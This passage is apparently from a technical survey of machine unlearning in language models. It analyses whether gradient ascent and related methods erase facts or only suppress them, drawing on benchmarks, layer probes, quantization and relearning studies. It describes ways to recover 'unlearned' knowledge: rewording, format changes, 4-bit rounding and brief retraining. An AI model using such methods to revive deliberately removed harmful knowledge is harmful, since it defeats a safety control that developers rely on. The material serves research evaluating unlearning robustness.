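The result can also depend on which wordings are tested. *Cascade* (2026) uses five kinds of query for each fact: the original question, a paraphrase, an indirect question, a partial clue and an explicit request to extract the answer. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) scores each fact by the paraphrase that recovers it best instead of by the average, which makes sense when a single surviving wording is enough to leak the fact. Even small grammatical changes can matter. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*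 (2026) compared nine kinds of English paraphrase and found that those that changed a modal verb left the correct answer most accessible after unlearning.

### The same facts in four formats

Ye and colleagues built their ORT benchmark to measure how much forgetting depends on format. It covers 200 well-known people, each with at least ten test items in each of four formats: simple questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple choice and split-token questions. Each multiple-choice item tests the same knowledge as a fill-in-the-blank item, and each split-token question tests the same knowledge as a simple question. The published averages come from the first 100 people, with a separate unlearning run for each person.

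In a preliminary test, GA cut the average probability of the correct answer by 48.95% on fill-in-the-blank items but by only 20.03% on multiple choice, where the answer is a letter that the training never targeted. Rejection tuning trains the model to answer questions about the person with a refusal such as "I don't know". Its results varied even more with format: it cut the probability by 58.12% on simple questions, 34.03% on fill-in-the-blank items and about 5% on multiple choice.

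The preliminary test also included NPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), which here trains the model to prefer a refusal to its original answer. The full benchmark applies all four methods to Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and its Llama 3 results repeat the figures above. Each cell in the table shows the percentage fall in the answer's probability, first for facts to be forgotten and then for facts to be kept.

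| Model and method | Simple question | Fill-in-the-blank | Multiple choice | Split-token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GA | 42 / 8 | 49 / 21 | 20 / 8 | 15 / 4 |
| Llama 3, NPO | 47 / 6 | 53 / 21 | 20 / 7 | 17 / 5 |
| Llama 3, rejection tuning | 58 / 48 | 34 / 29 | 6 / 5 | 19 / 14 |
| Llama 3, DPO | 49 / 33 | 27 / 20 | 4 / 1 | 12 / 6 |
| Mistral, GA | 42 / 16 | 41 / 16 | 3 / 1 | 55 / 42 |
| Mistral, NPO | 53 / 27 | 55 / 32 | 4 / 1 | 80 / 72 |
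| Mistral, rejection tuning | 33 / 13 | 24 / 35 | 11 / 12 | rise of 3 / rise of 7 |
| Mistral, DPO | 36 / 16 | 38 / 29 | 11 / 11 | 51 / 45 |

The second numbers change how some of the results look. Rejection tuning on Llama 3 seems to do best on simple questions, but it harms recall of the facts to be kept almost as much as recall of the facts to be forgotten. The model has mostly learned to refuse questions in that format. Ye and colleagues point out that the large split-token drops on Mistral also come mainly from general damage to the model. Their NPO model produced no meaningful text for a fill-in-the-blank item about Stephen King, so some of the apparent forgetting may be local collapse.

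For GA and NPO, the contrast between fill-in-the-blank and multiple choice remains after these adjustments on both models, but its size varies. On Llama 3, GA lowered the probability of the correct letter from 71.5% to 57.2%. If the items have four options, this is 31% of the fall that complete forgetting would produce, compared with 49% for fill-in-the-blank items. The uncorrected figure of 20% makes the gap look larger. On Mistral, the corrected figure for multiple choice is only 5%, compared with 41% for fill-in-the-blank, so the Mistral result is much better evidence for a patch. GA is not the only method with a small drop on multiple choice. Even concept redirection, which Ye and colleagues designed to work across formats, cut the letter's probability by only 24.5% on Llama 3.

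In these runs, GA and NPO trained on more than 300 passages of ordinary prose about each person, not on one wording as in the check described above. None of the four test formats was the trained one, and the published figures don't include the drop on the training passages, so we can't compute transfer exactly. Fill-in-the-blank items are the closest substitute for those passages because their sentences resemble prose and their answers use the same tokens. Compared with fill-in-the-blank items, forgetting was about as strong on simple questions and much weaker on multiple choice.

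This pattern fits the algebra, in which wordings with the same answer token use the same rows of the final map, while a letter answer uses other rows. Ye and colleagues may not have changed that map, because they trained low-rank adapters, which engineers usually attach to the layers below it. But a change just below the map can have the same effect if it alters the model's internal activity in a way that lowers the score of "1947" relative to its rival and leaves the scores of "A" and "B" roughly the same.

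The averages also don't show what happened to individual facts. GA lowered the average fill-in-the-blank probability on Llama 3 from 77% to 40%, still far above a threshold such as one in a thousand. That average could mean that every fact became somewhat less likely, or that half became very unlikely and the other half barely changed. Each multiple-choice item has a fill-in-the-blank partner, so comparing results within pairs would test the argument more directly than comparing two averages. It could show whether the correct letter stays likely when the written answer has become very unlikely.

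### When rewording recovers the answer and when it doesn't

By contrast, Shao and colleagues report that rewording a question rarely recovered the unlearned answer. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 800 pairs of facts in ten languages, then unlearned one fact of each pair in a single language, using one question per fact. They kept three rewordings of each question out of the training. After unlearning, scores on the rewordings differed from those on the trained questions by no more than 3.7 percentage points across six methods, including GA and NPO.

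Collapse can explain this for GA, but less easily for NPO. In the language used for unlearning, the NPO models' average fell from 0.77 to 0.08 on the forgotten facts, but only from 0.76 to 0.74 on the matched facts. Forgetting spread to new questions while similar facts in that language survived. The rewordings share the answer with the trained question, and Hinterleitner and colleagues' gradient measurements suggest that the answer influences a text's gradient more than the question does, so the alignment account would predict high transfer here.

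The strength of the unlearning may also have contributed. A model that Shao and colleagues trained without the forgotten facts scored 0.21 on them, because even a wrong answer shares some words with the right one. The NPO models scored well below this baseline, so the unlearning had overshot, and overshooting can lower scores even for poorly aligned wordings. Scores this low also leave little room to see differences between wordings. Measuring the logit gap earlier in the run would distinguish high alignment from overshooting.

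Rewording the questions made more difference to the facts the model was supposed to keep, which scored up to 20.7 points lower on new questions than on those used for retain training. A retain set can therefore protect particular wordings more than the facts behind them, so a test that repeats the retain questions will overstate how much the model has kept.

When the questions were translated, the results depended on which language was used for unlearning. With GA plus a retain term, the average score on English questions was still 0.519 after unlearning in Bengali, but the average score on Bengali questions was only 0.009 after unlearning in English. Unequal gradient lengths would allow this asymmetry, but the method also severely damaged the facts that were meant to be kept, so the forgetting across languages may not be entirely due to transfer.

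Forgetting spreads less when the type of question changes. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took claims from scientific papers and wrote multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and assertion–reason questions about each. They split the questions into two sets by type, unlearned one set and tested both. With GA plus a retain term on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the share of exact answers to computer science questions fell from 94.21% to 58.20% on the unlearned set. On the other set it fell only from 89.17% to 88.24%, less than 3% of the drop on the unlearned set. Scores on the facts to be kept fell by 7 to 11 points, more than scores on the other set of questions about the claims to be forgotten.

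The result was very different in the reverse direction. When Paul and colleagues unlearned the second set, scores fell by 5.6 points on that set and by 15.9 on the first. That gives a transfer ratio of 2.8, which means little because the second set's drop was small and no larger than the drop of about 6 points on the facts to be kept. The model may simply be more likely to get the first set's questions wrong after any disturbance.

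Some of their Llama 3 runs need even more caution. On medical claims, NPO with a retain term and training of all the weights lowered the score on the trained set from 72% to 27% and on the untrained set from 56% to 15%. These runs shouldn't count as evidence for fact-level erasure, because the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from 65% to 47%. Scores on both sets of facts to be kept rose, but such a method keeps training on text from those sets, so high scores there don't rule out wide damage elsewhere.

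### The same run after different training histories

For their experiment with six training orders, Yu and colleagues wrote 40 prompts asking for help with something harmful, and paired each prompt with two compliant openings and a refusal. One opening was "To make" and the other was "You can try the following steps to make", each followed by the harmful item. They taught these three responses to Llama-3.2-3B in separate stages, then applied GA to the second opening for 20 passes through the data.

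They call forgetting superficial when only the trained opening becomes unlikely, and deep when both openings do. Four orders led to superficial forgetting and two to deep forgetting, in which both openings became less likely than the refusal. The outcomes began to separate after the fifth pass and were clear by the tenth.

Forgetting was deep only in the two cases where the model had learned the unlearned opening first. If order made no difference and two of the six cases were deep by chance, the probability of getting these two would be one in fifteen. Two of the orders isolate the effect because both ended with training on the other opening and differed only in whether the unlearned opening came before or after the refusal. Forgetting was deep when the unlearned opening came before the refusal and superficial when it came after.

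This is a serious problem for any version of the argument based on the loss alone. The six runs shared the same loss, forget set, optimizer and learning rate, so the difference has to come from the starting weights. The argument therefore predicts a patch only for a model in which breaking both wordings requires a substantially larger weight change than breaking one, and someone who knows only the algorithm and the forget set can't tell whether that holds.

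One possible explanation is gradient alignment, which Yu and colleagues neither measured nor proposed. Two further stages of training may have overwritten most of the weights specific to the opening the model learned first. The probability of that opening would then depend largely on weights it shares with the other compliant opening, so GA would lower the probability of both. If the model learned the opening later, more of the weights specific to it would be intact, and GA could lower its probability through those.

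This interpretation can be tested by calculating the predicted transfer (the cosine times the ratio of gradient lengths) before GA starts. It should be higher in the two models that later forgot deeply. The experiment used plain stochastic gradient descent, which matches the Euclidean formula better than AdamW does. It also trained low-rank adapters, so the calculation would have to use the adapter weights.

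Differences in the speed of unlearning could also explain the result. In their larger experiments, Yu and colleagues found that unlearning is usually slowest right after the model has learned the material. They unlearned a standard refusal and measured the average fall in the log probability of that refusal and 20 rephrasings. With GA on Llama-3.1-8B, the fall was 14.9 when the refusal training had come first of four stages and 2.9 when it had come last. If the same holds in the smaller experiment, the deep cases may have been further past the threshold after the same number of passes. Their other opening could then have fallen through overshooting, without any special alignment. Comparing the six models at equal drops in the trained opening would help to decide between the two explanations.

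The experiment is also small, and its wordings are openings of an answer, not statements of a fact. Unlearning might make both openings less likely by making the model refuse more often, without removing any of the information that would have followed them.

### Facts learned from one description or several

The number of ways a fact was worded in training may also affect whether other wordings are forgotten. If training on several descriptions leads a model to store the fact in weights that all wordings use, the wordings' gradients should be better aligned, and GA on one wording should lower the probability of the others more. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) come close to testing this prediction in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*.

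The models learned each invented fact from either one description or several paraphrases. One dataset held 862 facts about 100 fictitious people, mostly family relations and biographical details, and the other held questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. A typical pair of descriptions is "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father" and "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry". Learning from paraphrases made the facts easier to retrieve through new wordings even before any unlearning. On the family data, Llama 2 gave the correct answer in an unseen wording an average probability of 0.68 after learning from paraphrases and 0.47 after learning from one description. This suggests that the wordings came to share more of the stored fact.

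They then unlearned some of the facts with GA or with task vectors. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model heavily on the forget texts and subtracts the resulting weight change from the original model. In separate runs, the forget texts were the original descriptions, one new description per fact, or several new ones. They scored each run on wordings used in neither the learning nor the unlearning. The score measured how fast the forgotten facts fell relative to the facts to be kept. A score of 0.5 meant that both fell at the same rate, and higher scores meant more selective forgetting.

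Models that had learned from paraphrases did at least as well in 44 of 48 comparisons. That count overstates the evidence, because half of the comparisons use a score that isn't adjusted for how well the model knew the facts beforehand. When two models forget equally selectively, the one that knew more beforehand gets a higher unadjusted score. On the adjusted score, the paraphrase-trained models did at least as well in about four-fifths of the comparisons.

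GA on one new description per fact is the best test of the alignment prediction, because both kinds of model then unlearn the same amount of text. In this test, learning from paraphrases raised the adjusted score in all four combinations of model and dataset, but only by 0.01 to 0.06. GA on the original descriptions is a weaker test, because the paraphrase-trained models then unlearn several wordings per fact instead of one, which should increase transfer by itself.

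The direction of the result fits the prediction, but the score Wu and colleagues use doesn't measure transfer alone. It can improve because forgetting spreads further to new wordings or because unlearning does less damage to the facts meant to be kept. A proper test would compare the drop on an unseen wording with the drop on the trained wording at the same point in the run.

Shared encoding can also link a fact to others learned with it. In another experiment, the models learned the family data from short paragraphs, each covering many facts about one person. When GA was meant to remove some of those facts and leave the rest, the adjusted score stayed between 0.45 and 0.54, so the two groups fell at about the same rate. Writing the same paragraphs in one-fact sentences raised the score by 0.10 to 0.14 for GA on new descriptions. If learning facts together aligns their gradients, unlearning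 one will also weaken the others, so high transfer to new wordings is evidence of fact-level erasure only if the model has kept the neighbouring facts.

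## Finding where the weights changed and by how much

Tests on other wordings show how far the forgetting spread, but not how the weights changed. Premises 3 and 4 are that the weights moved only a little and that the change is on the output side. Behavioural tests can't establish either, because a patch could be in an early layer and erasing the fact itself could take only a small change.

"Where the change lies" can mean either the weights that moved or the layers where the answer starts to score lower than alternatives. These can be different places, because a change in an early layer may not affect the answer until much later in the network. Most published evidence concerns the second meaning.

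### How much of the smallest change falls in the final map

For the final matrix W, which turns the internal activity h into scores, the gradient of the loss on one token is

$$\nabla_W\,\ell=(p-e_y)\,h^\top$$

where p lists the probabilities of all tokens and e_y has a 1 for the correct token and zeros elsewhere.

The final matrix is the first to receive a gradient, but that doesn't mean it moves the most. Let g_l be the part of the logit gap's gradient that belongs to layer l. If only that layer may change, the smallest change that lowers the gap by d has size d/|g_l|. If all layers may change, layer l accounts for this share of the squared size of the smallest change:

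$$\frac{|g_l|^2}{\sum_j|g_j|^2}$$

The final matrix accounts for half only if its gradient is as long as the gradient of the rest of the network combined. If the matrix and 32 layers below it all had gradients of equal length, its share would be 3%. Premise 4 is a claim about gradient lengths, so an engineer can check it for a given text with one backward pass before the run starts.

If AdamW acted as pure sign steps, every weight would move by the same amount, and each layer's share of the squared size of the change would equal its share of the weights. In Llama 2 7B, the final matrix would account for about 2%, since it holds about 131 million of the 6.7 billion weights. The layers could still contribute very unequally to the drop in the gap. So for a run with AdamW, "the change lies on the output side" makes more sense as a claim about where the change takes effect than as one about how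 far each layer moved.

### Growth in the last layer

A theorem in *Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) singles out the last layer, but only for runs that go on indefinitely. It covers multilayer perceptrons, which are plain stacks of layers without attention. If GA drives the loss to infinity, the scores, which are the product of the final weights and the activity that reaches them, must grow without limit. If that activity stays bounded, the final weights must grow without limit too. If it doesn't, the gradients of the final weights become arbitrarily large at some steps.

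A second theorem shows that the gradients of earlier layers also grow without limit if the activity stays bounded, the layers in between don't cancel the signal travelling backwards, and the loss gradient keeps a fixed share of its length along the final matrix's most strongly amplified direction. Together, the two theorems establish where growth must begin, but not that it stays there.

Transformers normalise the activity before the final map, so they resemble the bounded case. But engineers often train only low-rank adapters and keep the final map and the normalisation frozen. The scores are then bounded, so GA can't drive the loss to infinity and the theorem's starting condition fails. The adapter weights can still grow, because the normalisation removes the extra size before it reaches the scores.

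Garg and colleagues observed such growth when they trained rank-4 adapters on Phi-1.5, a language model with about 1.3 billion weights, to forget 10% of the authors in TOFU, using GA with a retain term. Over 1,000 iterations, the gradients in the feedforward layers grew to a size of about 100,000, and the feedforward weights and gradients grew much faster than those in the attention layers. In earlier experiments on TOFU, with plain GA and 1% of the authors, forgetting was best at the sixth step, so most of the 1,000 iterations probably came long after the forget texts had become unlikely. These results are therefore weak evidence about where the smallest sufficient change lies.

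### What image classifiers show

The clearest case of forgetting at the output comes from image classifiers. A classifier's final matrix has one row per class, and the network picks the class whose row best matches the image's features, which are the activations just before that matrix. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) prove in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* that, under certain assumptions, the row for a forgotten class turns to point away from that class's features.

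Their Proposition 2 assumes "neural collapse", a pattern that often appears late in the training of classifiers. All images of a class then have the same features, called the class mean, and the class means have equal lengths and are as far apart in angle as possible. The proposition also assumes that the features don't change during unlearning. The loss combines GA on the forgotten class, ordinary training on the other classes and a penalty on the squared size of the classifier's weights. With μ_k for the mean of the forgotten class k, the best weights are

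$$w_k=-(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k,\qquad w_i\propto\alpha\,\mu_i+\beta\,\mu_k\quad(i\neq k)$$

where α, β and γ lie between 0 and 1. The row for the forgotten class points directly away from its old direction, and each other row tilts slightly towards the forgotten class. The network then never assigns a training image of the forgotten class to that class.

This proof doesn't establish premise 4, because it fixes the features, so only the classifier can change. It also doesn't establish that the change is the smallest one, because the penalty measures how far the final weights are from zero, not from where they started. Suppose there are ten classes and each classifier row starts equal to its class mean, with length 1. Closing the gap to one rival class then takes a change of 0.79, while the reversal in the proposition moves the forgotten class's row by between 1 and 2.

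The experiments give better evidence because most of them let the whole network change. Gao and colleagues froze each unlearned network's features and trained a new linear classifier (a "linear probe") on them, using labelled images of every class, including the forgotten one. If the probe recognises the forgotten class, the features still separate it from the others. The table shows the average accuracy on the forgotten class for networks that unlearned one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

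| Network | Its own output | Linear probe on its features |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 77.4% |
| GA with a retain term | 0% | 67.1% |
| Training on random labels | 0% | 92.5% |

Random-label training left the features almost as separable as before. In one run, output accuracy fell to nearly zero within the first few iterations, while probe accuracy stayed high throughout. Gradient ascent with a retain term changed the features much more.

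The retrained network never saw the forgotten class, yet its features separate that class better than the GA network's do. On CIFAR-100, the probe did better on a retrained network than on the original (85% against 75%). As Gao and colleagues point out, features learned from some classes are useful for others. Separable features therefore don't prove that a network retains information about a class, and the 67% after GA can't count as leftover information without a comparison to the result after retraining.

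Judged by outputs alone, training only the final classifier worked about as well as training the whole network. In a test that used gradient ascent with a retain term to forget three CIFAR-10 classes, training only the classifier gave scores of 0% on the forgotten classes and 93.7% on the rest, while training the whole network gave 0.01% and 93.3%. Changing only the classifier is therefore enough to pass the usual test, but this doesn't show that unrestricted training makes the same change.

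Unlearning can reverse a classifier's row for "airplane" without affecting other classes much, because that row matters only for airplanes. But a language model uses its row for "1947" in every sentence where the year can occur. Reversing the row would damage predictions in all of them, and a retain term would penalize that damage if the retain texts contained the year. The output-side change in a language model should therefore depend on context, which the layers just below the final map can make possible.

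### Restoring parts of a language model

In the best-known search for these layers, from 2024, Hong and colleagues unlearned ten well-known concepts, such as Harry Potter, in each of two models that are now old, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B-Instruct. They then put parts of the original model back into the unlearned one and measured how much of the original output returned.

They treated the feedforward part of each layer, the MLP, as a memory. Its first stage compares the current activity x with a set of learned patterns and produces one coefficient per pattern. Its second stage holds a value vector for each pattern, and the MLP outputs the sum of the value vectors weighted by the coefficients:

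$$M=f(W_K\,x)\,W_V=m\,W_V$$

On this view, the value vectors in W_V store the knowledge, and the coefficients m determine how strongly the model uses each piece of it. Attention then carries information between positions in the text.

The recovery score compares token scores over the next 30 tokens with the original model's. It is 1 minus the squared error after restoration divided by the squared error before it, so 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. Hong and colleagues generally restored five neighbouring layers at a time and averaged over ten questions per concept.

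| Restored part | Recovery score |
|---|---|
| MLP value vectors, at any depth | below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs, from the 15th layer on | at least 0.3 |
| Attention outputs, from the 27th layer on | above 0.4 |
| MLP coefficients of the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Attention outputs and coefficients together | peak above 0.9 |

The result for the value vectors is strong evidence that these runs did not work by rewriting them, at least not within any group of five layers. The score of 0.8 for the coefficients shows that the suppression passes through the late coefficients, but not that unlearning changed the weights in those layers. Unlike value vectors, which are weights, coefficients are activations that the model computes for each input. A coefficient in the last layer depends on x, which depends on every layer below. If unlearning had changed only an early layer, the late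 coefficients would still differ, and restoring them would still bring back the original output.

Coefficients restored in the last layers also have an advantage because they are close to the output, so few altered layers remain to distort their effect on the scores. The recovery score covers the scores of all tokens, so it rises when the model becomes more like the original in overall style as well as when it recovers the forgotten fact. The runs used GA with a retain term or DPO, not plain GA, and DPO can change a model's answering style considerably.

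Hong and colleagues also compared the final map before and after unlearning and found cosine similarities above 0.999. This rules out a large-scale rewrite, but a cosine over the whole matrix can barely detect the narrow change that premise 4 suggests. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens, so if all rows had equal length, flipping the sign of fifteen tokens' rows would still leave the cosine at 0.9991. A better check would compare the row for each answer token and each of its rivals with the same row before unlearning. Hong and colleagues leave open whether such small changes matter.

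Ye and colleagues found format-dependent forgetting with low-rank adapters, which is another reason to doubt that rewriting the final map from activity to tokens is essential. "Output side" is therefore best understood as altered gating in the late layers, which changes how strongly the model draws on what it has stored.

Late gating may also help explain some of the side effects, because many facts pass through the same late layers and a change there could easily affect more than the forget set. In a separate test that did include plain GA, Hong and colleagues found that the more a run changed answers about the target concept, the more it changed answers to unrelated questions. MEMIT, which edits selected MLP weights directly, showed less of this effect. The test doesn't isolate late gating as the cause.

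### Reading the answer layer by layer

Researchers can also apply the final map to the activity of an earlier layer to see which tokens would rank highest at that point, a technique called the logit lens. If late layers hide a stored answer, the correct token should rank high in the middle of the network and drop near the end.

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, tracked the first token of the correct answer in this way after GA. Its rank rose quickly in the middle layers, at a depth that varied with the kind of knowledge, and stayed high through the final layers instead of dropping. This looks like incomplete forgetting, and other results from the same paper support that reading. When Wang and colleagues used GA to remove 5% of the TOFU authors from a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, the correct answers still had an average length-adjusted probability of 83%,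 compared with 15% in a model that had never learned those authors. A run with so little forgetting can't show where suppression happens. The forgetting may have been limited because they tuned each method's learning rate to preserve a similar level of general ability.

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, studied runs that had gone further. They trained the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model to unlearn facts about celebrities, stopping when its accuracy on three-option questions had fallen to chance. They then used the logit lens to check whether each layer ranked the correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. In a model without the knowledge, this should happen half the time. After GA with a retain term, it happened only about 20% of the time in layers 18 to 27, roughly the last third of the network.

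With a result that far below chance, someone who always chose the lower-ranked answer would be right about 80% of the time, so these layers still distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. The training has reversed the preference without removing the information. This is the best evidence here for suppression in the late part of a language model, but it comes from a comparison between two answers and doesn't show whether the change to the weights was small.

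Yang and colleagues also looked for the units responsible. Their influence score for a unit with activity h is

$$A=h\cdot\frac{\partial p}{\partial h}$$

where p is the probability of the correct answer. A positive score means that the unit's activity supports the answer, and a negative score means that it works against it. If unlearning erased the knowledge, positive influence should shrink. If it hid the knowledge, positive influence should survive and new negative influence should appear. For most methods they tested, negative influence grew by much more than positive influence fell. With GA and a retain term, positive influence fell only in the last layers. The units with new negative influence, which they call "spurious unlearning neurons", appeared mainly in the query and key parts of attention, which decide how much each token draws on the others.

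The influence score has a bias that could produce part of this pattern. When two answers compete, the slope of an answer's probability p contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.09 when p is 0.9 and 0.25 when p is 0.5. Lowering the probability from 0.9 to 0.5 therefore nearly triples every influence, positive and negative, even if no unit changes its role. This would look like a large rise in negative influence with no fall in positive influence. Yang and colleagues were surprised that both rose in some units, which this factor may partly explain. It can't explain the whole pattern, because a version of the training that penalises new negative influence also brought accuracy down to the threshold but left a different pattern. Computing the influence on the logit gap instead of the probability would remove the bias.

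Garg and colleagues found the fastest growth in the feedforward weights, and Hong and colleagues recovered the most activity through the MLP coefficients, but Yang and colleagues found the suppressing units mainly in attention. They measured different things: the growth of weights over a long run, the return of activity after a restoration, and the influence of single units. They also used different models and stopping points. The three studies agree that the late layers play a large part in why the model stops giving the answer, but not on which component is responsible.

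The results here neither show nor rule out that the weights change most in earlier layers. Restoration, the logit lens and influence scores all describe the activity in a layer, which depends on the weights below it. To find out which weights changed, an engineer has to subtract the old weights from the new ones layer by layer. The engineer can then test which changes matter by putting back the original weights of one layer at a time, including the first stage of the MLP and the query and key matrices, and measuring the logit gap of each wording.

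### What rounding the weights shows about size

The most striking evidence that unlearning makes small changes comes from quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. In one common scheme, a group of weights shares a step size Δ, and the computer rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of Δ. With N bits per weight, Zhang and colleagues give the step as

$$\Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

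Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.08. With 4 bits, the step Δ is 0.08/8 = 0.01. All weights between 0.025 and 0.035 round to 0.03, so if unlearning moves a weight from 0.0312 to 0.03125, the change disappears. But a weight of 0.03498 that moves up by the same 0.00005 crosses the boundary and rounds to 0.04. If weights are spread evenly between boundaries, a movement of 0.00005 crosses one in 0.5% of cases. With 8 bits, the step is sixteen times smaller and the share rises to 8%.

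Zhang and colleagues tested GA and NPO, each alone and with two kinds of retain term, on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. With the four methods that use a retain term, unlearned models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised this to 83%. These averages exclude plain GA. In one case, a model unlearned using GA with a penalty on changed predictions kept 13% of its knowledge of the novels before rounding and about 89% after.

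*QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026), a follow-up study, directly measured how much GA with a retain term changed the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had learned the same kind of news articles. The average change was 0.00003, and the largest was 0.0165. About 83% of the weights did not change at all, and more than 99.9% stayed in the same 4-bit bucket.

The size of this change depends heavily on how it is measured. No single weight moved by more than 0.0165. But if 17% of 6.7 billion weights changed and the average change across all weights is 0.00003, the Euclidean length of the change is at least 5.9, because small changes to so many weights add up.

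The 83% could mean that training selected a small set of weights, or it could result from the number format. The weights that changed moved by about 0.00017 on average. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 0.02 are 0.00012 apart. If the run stored its weights in that format, many small updates would have been lost to rounding, and a weight could move only in jumps of about this size. Mishra and Mehreen don't establish which explanation is right.

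Their 4-bit bucket width of about 0.268 is also unusually large. It implies a range of more than 4 between the smallest and largest weights, and they put the usual width at 0.05 to 0.1 in their introduction. Practical schemes usually use a separate width for each small group of weights, so that a few extreme values don't determine the width for all the others. With narrower buckets, more weights cross a boundary.

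Sharing buckets doesn't fully explain why the knowledge returns, either. Suppose a thousand weights each rise by 0.00005, for a total of 0.05, and all affect the logit gap equally. After rounding with a step of 0.01, about five of them move to the next bucket, which is 0.01 higher, so the total is again about 0.05. If the weights lie evenly across their buckets and the gap is linear in the weights, the expected effect of unlearning survives rounding, even though 99.5% of the weights stay in their old bucket. With billions of weights, the random variation around that expectation would be small.

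Since much of the knowledge does return, at least one of these conditions must fail. Rounding may move the model much further than unlearning did. With a step of 0.01, the typical rounding error is about 0.003, nearly sixty times the movement of 0.00005. The gradients at the rounded weights may then differ from the ones GA followed, so the small change no longer points in a direction that lowers the gap. The weights may also be spread unevenly across their buckets, especially when the step is so wide that most of them sit in the same one or two. An engineer could test the first possibility by adding random noise of the same size as the rounding error to the unlearned weights. If the noise alone brings the answer back, shared buckets aren't the main cause.

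Whatever the mechanism, recovery after rounding doesn't distinguish a patch from erasure, because rounding could undo a small change that lowered the probability of every wording as easily as one that lowered the probability of a single wording. The result supports the claim that the change is small and fragile, but it is relevant to premise 5 only if someone also tests other wordings before and after rounding.

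### What keeps the change small

Zhang and colleagues attribute the small changes to low learning rates and retain terms, and simple arithmetic supports this. An AdamW step moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate, so at a rate of 0.00001, a hundred steps can't move any weight by much more than 0.001, whatever the loss. Mishra and Mehreen similarly show that the average movement of a weight is at most the learning rate times the number of updates times a limit on the gradient. The engineer sets the first two factors before training.

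Researchers also choose runs that stay close to the original weights. Yang and colleagues searched for the lowest learning rate that still reached their forgetting threshold, because higher rates often destroyed other knowledge. This is a sensible way to build a useful model, but the small weight change is then partly a result of the selection, so we can't cite it as evidence that GA leads to nearby solutions by itself.

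Retain terms have a similar effect. In the MUSE benchmark, the source of the news and book tests, GA with a retain term reduced the model's general performance by 18%, while GA without one eliminated nearly all of it, despite a low learning rate. Changing each weight slightly was thus enough to ruin the model when nothing protected the other texts. The damage depends on the direction of the change as well as its size.

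GA gives little reason to expect a small change in the weights. Its loss has no minimum where a run could settle, and in Garg and colleagues' long runs, the weights kept growing even with a retain term. Zhang and colleagues report that higher learning rates make forgetting more robust to rounding but somewhat impair other abilities. Training can therefore reach more distant weights that still satisfy the forgetting loss, so Premise 3 depends on the training setup as well as on the gradient.

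An engineer can estimate how close a run came to the smallest change. As before, let K be the table of inner products between the gradients of the trained wordings and **1** a list of ones. To first order, the smallest Euclidean change that lowers every trained gap by d has length

$$d\,\sqrt{\mathbf{1}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{1}}$$

If the ratio of the actual distance to this number is near 1, the run ended near the smallest change. A ratio of 50 means that most of the movement did not help lower those gaps. With AdamW, a ratio well above 1 is likely, because its sign-like steps also move weights that barely affect the gaps. A useful control is to train the same model on unrelated text with the same optimizer, learning rate and number of steps. If it moves equally far, the distance is due to the schedule rather than the forgetting loss.

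### Distance and relearning

If a small change to the weights leaves the knowledge in place, brief further training should bring it back, which is called relearning. If unlearning moved the weights by a distance D, moving them back by the same distance restores the original model. A small D therefore guarantees that a short path back exists, though training on the attacker's data may not follow it. A large D does not rule out a short path to recovering the knowledge.

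A large total distance D doesn't guarantee that a fact will be hard to relearn. In the earlier two-weight example, breaking one wording took a change of 2.9. Suppose the run also moves a third weight, which has no effect on the fact, by 10. D is then 10.4, but restoring the wording still takes a change of only 2.9. D counts every movement equally, while relearning depends only on the movements that affect the fact. A better predictor would measure the distance along the gradients of the forgotten wordings, ideally with wordings that weren't used in the unlearning.

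Yang and colleagues tested relearning in two models with 3 billion weights each, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. They retrained each unlearned model on 10% of the forget set, then tested it on other forgotten questions, all of which it had answered wrongly before retraining. In another test, they retrained each unlearned model on 1,000 general instructions unrelated to the forgotten facts. The table gives each model's highest accuracy during retraining, averaged over three runs. The first column shows each model's accuracy on facts to be kept, which was 89% for Llama and 75% for Qwen before unlearning.

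| Model and method | Facts to be kept, after unlearning | Forgotten facts, after retraining on 10% of the forget set | Forgotten facts, after general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GA | 58% | 68% | 17% |
| Llama, GA with a retain term | 81% | 48% | 33% |
| Llama, NPO | 78% | 18% | 19% |
| Qwen, GA | 36% | 53% | 64% |
| Qwen, GA with a retain term | 62% | 28% | 23% |
| Qwen, NPO | 73% | 23% | 18% |

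The questions have three options, so guessing gives 33%, and a rise from zero to a score below that is no evidence that knowledge returned. Llama's 68% and Qwen's 53% and 64% are well above 33%, so GA left much of the knowledge recoverable. All the figures are somewhat too high because each is the highest score across several learning rates, but this is hardly enough to explain how far these three are above chance.

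GA also did the most damage to the facts that were meant to stay. Yang and colleagues didn't report how far the weights moved, but this damage suggests that a run can disturb a model severely without making the forgotten facts harder to recover. Some of the recovery may be repair, since retraining on questions of the same type can restore a damaged ability to answer them. Retraining can't supply the missing facts, because the test questions were not in the retraining data.

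Facts that were not retrained also recovered, which suggests that GA did much of its suppression through weights that the forgotten facts share, so that retraining on a few could reverse it for all. If GA had lowered each fact through separate weights, retraining on some would do little for the others. The suppressing units that Yang and colleagues describe would fit this explanation. Shared suppression can lower many facts at once and still leave each of them stored, so wide transfer within the forget set is not enough to establish erasure.

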